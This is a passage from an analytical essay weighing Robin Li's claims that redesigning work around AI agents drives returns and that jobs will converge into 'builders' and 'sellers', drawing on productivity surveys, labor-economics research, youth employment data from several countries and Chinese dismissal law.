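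Other studies of companies reach different conclusions, partly because they measure different things. *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, a review of this research, distinguishes companies that invent AI from those that use it, and companies that build their own systems from those that buy them. A toolmaker with two hundred AI engineers and a bakery chain with a chatbot subscription might both count as "AI companies" in one dataset, but only the toolmaker might count in another.

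### Why surveys prove little

Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) contains the boldest figure in Li's favor. Microsoft surveyed 20,000 office workers in ten countries who already used AI, and reports that organizational factors, such as culture, manager support and training, account for 67% of AI's "real impact", compared with 32% for individual attitudes and behavior.

To get these percentages, Microsoft built a statistical model that predicted how much impact each worker reported from 29 other facts about that worker, mostly survey answers. It then randomly shuffled the workers' answers to one question and checked how much worse the predictions became. If shuffling the answers about managers makes the predictions much worse, managers count as important. Because this method only measures which answers tend to occur together, it can't show what would happen if a company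 changed its managers' behavior.

The "impact" is also self-reported, combining workers' answers about creativity, better first drafts, career prospects and wanting to stay at the company because of AI. Someone who likes her employer will probably praise its managers, call its culture open and say she wants to stay, even if AI has done little for her work. Microsoft acknowledges in its notes on method that the results are "not causal effects".

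The organizational factors also don't include redesign in Li's sense. A company with ordinary departments, job titles and layers of managers would score very well if its managers encouraged people to experiment.

Microsoft also states that most organizations aren't keeping up with their employees. Its evidence is a chart that groups workers by their own readiness for AI and their organization's. In the chart, 10% of workers are skilled but have an unready employer. But Microsoft grouped them by comparing both scores with the middle of the sample in each country. If every organization became twice as ready, the groups would stay the same size because the middle would rise too.

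Using audited profits instead of opinions would solve only part of the problem, because well-run companies may both redesign their work and earn more for other reasons. Suppose that redesign has no effect, and that 50 well-run companies grow by 10% a year while 50 badly run ones grow by 2%. If most of the well-run companies have redesigned and most of the badly run ones haven't, the redesigned companies will still show faster growth on average.

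| | Well run (10% growth) | Badly run (2% growth) | Average growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redesigned | 40 companies | 10 companies | 8.4% |
| Not redesigned | 10 companies | 40 companies | 3.6% |

Companies that redesigned grow more than twice as fast as those that didn't, even though the redesign had no effect. Any survey that asks executives whether they redesigned and how much they have gained from AI can produce a gap like this one. Surveying more companies wouldn't remove it, since 10,000 companies with the same mixture would show the same gap.

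Microsoft's usage data is more useful here than its survey. The number of active agents on its office platform grew 15-fold in the year to March 2026. Microsoft counts an agent as active if it works at least once in four weeks, whereas Baidu counts agents that work on a given day, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, most of Microsoft's customers had presumably not adopted anything like Li's three principles, and growth of that size among them makes Baidu's sevenfold rise look unremarkable.

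### Gains that never reach the accounts

AI may also be saving work that nobody counts. If 1,000 employees each save 3.6 hours a week on email, as the regular Copilot users did, the total equals the working hours of about 90 full-time employees. None of this appears in the company's profit unless employees use the time to produce more or the company hires fewer people. Dillon and colleagues found no increase in the number of documents employees completed, and they couldn't see how good the documents were. Employees also did less email outside working hours, which benefits them but doesn't appear in their employer's accounts.

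Dillon and colleagues note that the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that the widespread use of AI chatbots in Denmark had no measurable effect on workers' earnings or hours. AI can help employees even when finance directors can't find a financial gain.

This partly supports Li. Saved time comes in pieces of ten or fifteen minutes spread across hundreds of people, and someone has to decide to turn it into a new product or an extra customer. A company could do that by redesigning jobs, but it could also give each team a higher target.

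### Could AI do the work?

A simpler explanation for poor returns before 2026 is that the models weren't good enough. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for and counted how often the result was at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for its new model Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other leading models.

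Suppose a company gives an agent 100 projects that would each take an employee ten hours. An employee spends one hour checking each result and redoes any failed projects from the beginning.

| Share of projects the agent completes well | Work saved | Time spent checking | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 25 hours | 100 hours | −75 hours |
| 21% | 210 hours | 100 hours | 110 hours |
| 41.3% | 413 hours | 100 hours | 313 hours |

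The company goes from a loss to a large saving without changing any job descriptions. In 2025 it would have been right to conclude that agents cost more than they saved, and a redesign that handed them whole projects would have prolonged the loss until better models arrived. Executives who base their complaints on the past two years of spending are therefore partly complaining about models that companies no longer need to use.

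But capability can't be the whole explanation either. The start-ups in the experiment by Kim and colleagues began their program in September 2025, when the best agents failed almost every project in the Remote Labor Index. Both groups of start-ups had the same models, but the founders who learned how other companies had reorganized found more uses for them and won more customers. The index counts only projects that an agent completes alone, while a founder can use AI for just the steps it does well, even if those are only three out of ten. Finding those steps and arranging the rest of the work around them is a form of redesign that can help even when the model is weak.

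Better models could make redesign more or less important. An agent that completes a whole project needs fewer people to coordinate around it, so a company might get most of the benefit without reorganizing. Or the agent might finish projects so quickly that the company's monthly approval meeting becomes the main delay. Companies that have kept their old structure will provide a useful test as they adopt the models of late 2026. If their profits rise about as much as those of similar companies that reorganized, the limits of earlier models were the main obstacle. If only the reorganized companies' profits rise, Li's explanation will look considerably stronger.

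## Will jobs converge into builders and sellers?

Jobs probably won't converge into builders and sellers, except perhaps in companies that resemble Baidu. Li's forecast that jobs will not disappear fits the employment figures so far. But his forecast that they will converge into these two roles leaves out the people who check work, make repairs, nurse patients and make decisions. It also doesn't cover what the remaining jobs will pay or how a beginner will get one.

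In a forecast that Xinhua quoted in full, Li said that jobs would not disappear but would converge into roughly two kinds. Builders would create new things. Sellers would handle communication and connection between people, so that the people they deal with develop feelings toward them and come to trust them. Li used the English words "builder" and "seller" in a Chinese sentence, and 凤凰网科技's *李彦宏预言AI时代就业* (2026) explains them as "creator" (创造者) and "connector" (连接者).

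Li describes builders as people who create something "new", a word that TechNode's paraphrase omits. A baker who makes the same loaf every morning would be a builder under the paraphrase, but under Li's own wording she is one only when she invents a new loaf.

### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Labor economists usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks, because a machine rarely takes over everything one person does. David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane set out the idea in "The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change" (2003). Computers replaced people in tasks that follow rules a programmer can write down, such as adding up a column of figures. They helped people solve unfamiliar problems and handle complex communication. They made little difference to tasks such as cleaning a room, which are easy for people but hard to describe in rules. AI can now do some tasks that nobody can write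 rules for, because a model can learn from examples.

In "Upstairs, Downstairs" (2002), the same three economists described how a large American bank divided up the tasks left to people after it began scanning checks. On one floor, software read most of the amounts, and managers split the remaining work into narrow jobs, such as typing in amounts the software couldn't read. On another floor, each clerk had handled one kind of problem, such as overdrafts or stopped payments. Once everyone could see the scanned checks, managers merged these jobs so that one clerk handled all of a given customer's problems.

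The second floor is a good precedent for Li's first principle. But the same technology led to narrower jobs on the first floor, so whether jobs converge depends on how managers combine the remaining tasks.

### Why losing easy tasks can raise pay

Autor and Thompson (2024), in *Does automation replace experts or augment expertise?*, compare the pay of school crossing guards and air traffic controllers, who both keep traffic from colliding. In the United States, a guard typically earns $36,370 a year and a controller $137,380. Nearly anyone can learn to be a crossing guard quickly, but few people can do a controller's work. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that the effect of automation on pay therefore depends on whether it removes the easy or the expert part of a job.

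Suppose a bank has 40 loan assessors who each handle 40 applications a week. Each assessor spends 30 hours copying figures from documents and 10 hours judging whether the applicants can repay. Few people in town can judge a borrower, so assessors earn $30 an hour, while clerks who only copy figures earn $18.

| | What assessors still do | Applications per assessor each week | Assessors needed for 1,600 applications | People able to do the job |
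|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | Copying and judging | 40 | 40 | Few |
| AI copies the figures | Judging | 160 | 10 | Few |
| AI judges the borrowers | Copying | 53 | 30 | Many |

If AI copies the figures, each assessor does four times as much skilled work. If cheaper loans then attract many more applicants, the bank will have to compete for the few people who can assess them, and pay may rise above $30. But if AI judges the borrowers, any clerk can do the remaining work, and pay will fall toward $18.

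The result depends heavily on demand. If the bank still gets 1,600 applications, 30 of the 40 assessors lose their jobs in the first case, and competition among them could push pay down. Autor and Thompson avoid this in their model by assuming that customers respond strongly to lower prices.

Their best real example is a pair of office jobs that computers changed in similar ways. Pay is per hour and adjusted for inflation.

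| | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Pay in 1980 | Pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Computers took over basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks, who were left with problems that require training and became fewer and better paid. Inventory clerks lost tasks such as computing prices and compiling inventories to computers, and were left with counting, weighing and shelving goods. They became more numerous and worse paid.

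Two occupations could differ for many reasons. For example, the growth of large warehouses probably created many of the new inventory jobs. So Autor and Thompson compared 303 occupations. They measured expertise by the wording of official job descriptions, assuming that descriptions of expert tasks use uncommon words specific to a field. When occupations lost expert tasks, pay tended to fall and employment tended to rise. The reverse tended to happen when they lost easy tasks.

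An agent that writes and tests programs takes expert tasks out of the Builder's job in Baidu's digital-human unit, so more people can do that job. By Autor and Thompson's reasoning, the number of Builders would rise, and a programmer who became one could lose much of the extra pay her training used to earn. She would keep more of that pay if the hard part of the job became spotting the agent's mistakes, since that still requires a programmer.

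According to MIT Sloan's account of the research, managers can choose to design specialized roles that keep the expert tasks, or to use automation to open a job to more people. Baidu could use the title "Builder" for either kind of job.

### Does AI make sellers more valuable?

Good evidence supports Li's view that working with people has become more valuable. The economist David Deming found in "The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market" (2017) that jobs requiring a lot of social interaction grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of the American workforce between 1980 and 2012. The share of jobs that involved a lot of math but little social interaction fell by 3.3 points.

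However, jobs that required both mathematical and social skills did best. People in these jobs both build and sell, like the forward-deployed engineers in Baidu's cloud business. Deming's evidence therefore favors combining building and selling in one job over sorting people into Li's two groups.

Deming's explanation also fits badly with Li's first principle. He argued that social skills make it easier for colleagues to trade tasks. An analyst who writes poorly can hand the report to a colleague who writes well, provided they understand each other. If one Builder and her agents take a request from start to finish, she has fewer colleagues to trade with, so this reason for valuing social skills weakens inside the company. Sellers would then depend on customers who want to deal with a person.

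Some customers will want a seller they trust, especially for a large or risky purchase. But trust alone doesn't guarantee good pay. Parents trust crossing guards with their children's lives, and home-care workers often win their clients' affection, yet both jobs pay low wages. A seller earns a lot only if few others could win the same trust.

### Six occupations that fit badly

Some important occupations fit only partly into Li's two groups, or not at all.

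| Occupation | Closest group | Essential work that belongs to neither |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Seller, when reassuring a patient | Giving the right dose, noticing that a patient is getting worse |
| Auditor | None | Refusing to approve accounts that are wrong |
| Safety inspector | None | Closing an unsafe building site |
| Judge | None | Deciding a dispute and giving reasons in law |
| Maintenance worker | Builder, if repairs count as creating | Keeping a thirty-year-old elevator safe |
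| Middle manager | Seller, inside the company | Choosing between two teams' requests and answering for the result |

Auditors and inspectors are the most serious omission, because Li's own plan needs more people like them to check what the agents produce. Investors have to trust an auditor, and she earns that trust by being willing to displease the company she audits. A seller in Li's sense tries to make the other side like her, which would be dangerous in an auditor.

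A judge needs public trust too, but the losing side must obey the ruling even if it dislikes the judge. AI might find the relevant cases and draft the judgment, though a court would still need someone with the legal authority to decide and a duty to justify the decision.

According to a contributed column in 钛媒体, Li believes AI can't replace a chief executive, because of the pressure and responsibility the role carries. The same reasoning applies to a judge, a ship's captain or the nurse in charge of a ward at night. If responsibility protects the chief executive's job, it should protect some of theirs, and the forecast that jobs will converge into builders and sellers needs at least a third group.

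Li's forecast can be tested only if some jobs would count as neither building nor selling. If we stretch the terms so that a nurse builds health, an inspector builds safety, and a judge sells the public on the law, then every possible job counts as one or the other, and no future labor market could prove him wrong.

### An economy or a technology company?

The division into builders and sellers fits a software company fairly well. Once a program exists, copying it costs almost nothing, so the company mainly needs people to improve it and people to persuade customers to use it. The investor Naval Ravikant recommended the same two skills as career advice in 2018, telling his followers that anyone who learned both to sell and to build would be unstoppable.

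Even Baidu needs workers who are neither builders nor sellers. Its driverless taxis, which operate in 28 cities according to Xinhua, need people to clean them, replace worn tires and deal with cars that stop in awkward places. Its data centers need electricians. Baidu could hire other companies for this work, in line with Li's idea of an asset-light company, and its own staff might then consist of builders and sellers. But the cleaners and electricians would still have the same jobs under another employer, so outsourcing wouldn't make the forecast true of the economy as a whole.

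Technology has also tended to increase the variety of jobs. In "New Frontiers" (2024), Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller estimated that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. Electricians, for example, may now specialize in solar panels or wind turbines. For Li to be right, AI would have to reverse a trend that continued as computers spread.

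Jobs might converge, because AI can supply expertise across several professions, which earlier machines couldn't. If they do, job titles should disappear from company payrolls and advertisements as tasks merge. Baidu could publish the number of distinct job titles it uses each year, which would test the forecast better than its number of agents.

### What has happened to employment so far?

Most research on AI and employment counts jobs, so it can test whether they are disappearing but not whether they are converging. The most detailed American evidence is in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. Employment at the companies studied rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. These figures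 are consistent with Li's claim that jobs are not disappearing.

Between 2022 and 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the rest. Relative to 2022 levels, young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than in the others. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

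The gap opened because companies hired fewer young people. Young workers in exposed occupations left or lost their jobs less often than before. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people mostly have AI do a task for them. It was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use AI to help them do the task themselves.

AI may be responsible for only part of this. In a sample going back to 2018, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had fallen about 18 percentage points behind that in the least exposed fifth. The gap shrank to 9 points when they adjusted for the share of college graduates in each occupation. When they also adjusted for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Adjusting for the share of graduates may remove some of AI's real effect,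 since AI is good at much of what colleges teach. The gap is also larger in these payroll records than in national surveys.

Remote work is another possible cause. Beginners are hard to train remotely, so companies may prefer people who already know the job. Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?*, reports research supporting this explanation. In the American payroll data, however, adjusting for remote work alone reduced the difference only from 18 to 15 points.

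Statistics Canada, by contrast, found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or caused more people to leave or lose their jobs, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). The agency compared the six months before November 2022 with the six months before August 2026.

| Hiring rate in Canada | Before November 2022 | Before August 2026 |
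|---|---|---|
| Ages 15–29, jobs with low exposure to AI | 4.0% | 3.3% |
| Ages 15–29, jobs where AI could more easily replace people | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| Coding-intensive jobs | 2.5% | 1.9% |

Youth hiring fell more in the jobs that AI affects least. Hiring for coding jobs also fell sharply, but it had been above 5% around 2020 and 2021, and companies may have hired too many programmers during the pandemic. The Canadian age group is also much wider than the American one and includes teenagers taking their first jobs in shops, which could hide a problem among recent graduates. Tahsin Mehdi, who co-wrote the study, has no doubt that AI is redefining jobs, but he said it may not be eliminating entire jobs yet.

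The French results are closer to the American ones. In *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI. Fewer contracts were also ending, and total employment at companies that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment elsewhere. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

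None of these studies covers China. China's official unemployment rate for people aged 16 to 24 who are not students reached 18.9% in August 2025, but a record 12.22 million students had graduated that summer and the economy was weak. The national rate doesn't separate occupations by their exposure to AI, so we can't use it to measure how much AI contributed.

Li's two groups are a poor guide to who is losing out. Software engineering looks like builder's work and customer service looks like seller's work, and both are among the fields where researchers worry most about beginners. How people learn a job may be a better guide. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that employment fell among young workers in occupations that rely on what textbooks and written procedures can teach, while it rose among experienced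 workers in occupations that rely on practice and mentoring.

### Does redesign add work or remove it?

Baidu's digital-human unit says its output per person rose by about 125%. At that rate, about 44 people can do what 100 did before. The unit can keep all 100 busy only if customers want 2.25 times as much work.

Demand for some kinds of work may well grow as prices fall. A small shop that could never afford a film crew, for example, might buy a computer-generated presenter. Demand for other work doesn't grow this way. A company with 500 employees needs 500 payslips a month however cheap they become, so a payroll department that doubles its productivity will need fewer people or other duties for them.

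People who expect redesign to add work also point out that new technology creates tasks nobody had thought of. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* presents research by the four economists behind "New Frontiers", who found that new kinds of work pay more because they require scarce expertise. For example, the factories the United States built during the Second World War seem to have helped local people move into better-paid, more expert jobs. According to 紫牛新闻, the economist He Fan similarly argued that the purpose of reorganizing is to make people more valuable with AI's support.

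French companies expect AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years, according to a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms in early 2026, described by Genre and Parpais. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), concludes that researchers can't yet determine the total effect, because companies have used AI for too short a time and still use it only modestly.

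Both views can be right for different companies. Redesign is likely to add jobs where lower prices bring in many new customers, and remove them where the amount of work is fixed. New jobs may also appear too late, or in the wrong city, for the people who lost their old ones.

### Baidu's workforce and Chinese dismissal law

Baidu's workforce was shrinking before agents spread through the company. Its annual reports show that headcount fell 21%, from about 45,500 at the end of 2021 to 35,900 at the end of 2024. In November 2025, Reuters reported that Baidu had begun another round of layoffs after a large quarterly loss. Reuters' sources said some teams could lose up to 40% of their staff, while jobs in AI and cloud computing were largely safe.

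Falling advertising income is enough to explain much of the decline in Baidu's workforce, so we can't conclude that agents replaced the people who left. But the decline gives the remaining employees a reason to doubt that the only purpose of merging five roles into one is to remove delays.

Chinese law makes it risky to dismiss someone just because AI can do the job. An employer may end a contract, with 30 days' notice or an extra month's pay, if the circumstances behind it have changed so much that the two sides can't carry it out, and they fail to agree on new terms. One technology company used this rule in 2024 to dismiss an employee surnamed Liu, who had collected map data by hand since 2009. The company had switched to AI and closed Liu's department.

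Arbitrators in Beijing ruled the dismissal unlawful. They reasoned that the company had chosen to adopt AI to stay competitive and had not been forced to by an unforeseeable outside event, so it could not make Liu bear the consequences. Beijing's labor authority published the case as an example in December 2025. The ruling doesn't bind later courts, but it shows employers how arbitrators are likely to reason.

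An employee with ten years' service and a salary of RMB 20,000 a month would normally receive RMB 200,000 after a lawful dismissal on this ground. If the dismissal were unlawful, she would normally receive RMB 400,000, or she could ask for her job back instead.

Chinese law still allows mass layoffs after a major technological change, provided the employer first tries to change the employees' contracts, consults them and reports its plan to the authorities. Redesigning jobs without layoffs also raises legal questions, because employment contracts must state what the job is. A company that wants its testers to become Builders generally needs their agreement, although courts accept some reassignments they consider reasonable.

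These rules protect people who already have a contract. A company that needs fewer employees can avoid most of the difficulty by not replacing those who leave, which is cheap and lawful but makes it harder for graduates to get hired. Permanent contracts are well protected in France too, and companies there also seem to be adjusting mainly by hiring less.

### How would a beginner learn the job?

Baidu's optimistic example is the new graduate in the digital-human unit who delivered a complete request in one day. The graduate followed it from the customer's problem to the finished program, and could see the same day whether the first idea had been right. Under the old system, a beginner in testing would have seen only the last step, and might have checked a hundred features without learning why customers wanted them. Somebody who handles a complete request every week could understand the whole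 business much sooner than a specialist.

The former quantum computing researcher on Baidu's Dazi team made a similar argument. According to the 钛媒体 column, he said that jobs are often separated by limits on the flow of knowledge and experience, and only partly by differences in ability. He was describing his own career, though, and a trained physicist has habits of testing and doubting that a typical beginner doesn't.

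The graduate can also deliver a feature without understanding it. If the agent wrote and tested the program, the graduate may not know which parts would fail with ten times as many users. Experienced programmers learned that by writing bad programs and having to repair them. The customer service employees in the study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond kept some of their gains without the AI assistant, but they had been choosing among suggested replies and writing their own, which teaches more than approving finished work.

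Training beginners also has to make financial sense for the company. An accounting firm might pay a trainee $50,000 a year and spend $15,000 a year of a senior accountant's time teaching her. If her routine work is worth $45,000 a year, the firm loses $40,000 over two years of training. If she then earns the firm $75,000 more than she costs over the rest of her time there, it comes out $35,000 ahead.

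If an agent can then do the routine work for $5,000 a year, what the trainee does in her first two years is worth no more than that. The firm loses $60,000 a year, or $120,000 in total, to gain the same $75,000. It stops hiring trainees and tries to hire experienced accountants from other firms. If the other firms do the same, in ten years there will be too few experienced accountants to check the agents.

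A firm could reduce this loss by training people faster. Trainees could work through old cases with known answers on their own, then compare their results with the agent's. The agent can also explain its steps at any hour without using the senior accountant's time. If this cut training from two years to one, the loss would be $60,000 and hiring trainees would be profitable again.

Otherwise somebody else has to share the cost. Trainees could accept lower pay, which favors those with wealthy parents. Governments could subsidize training, as many already do for young doctors in hospitals. Employers in the same trade could pay into a common fund, so a firm doesn't lose the money it spent on training when a competitor hires its trainees away.
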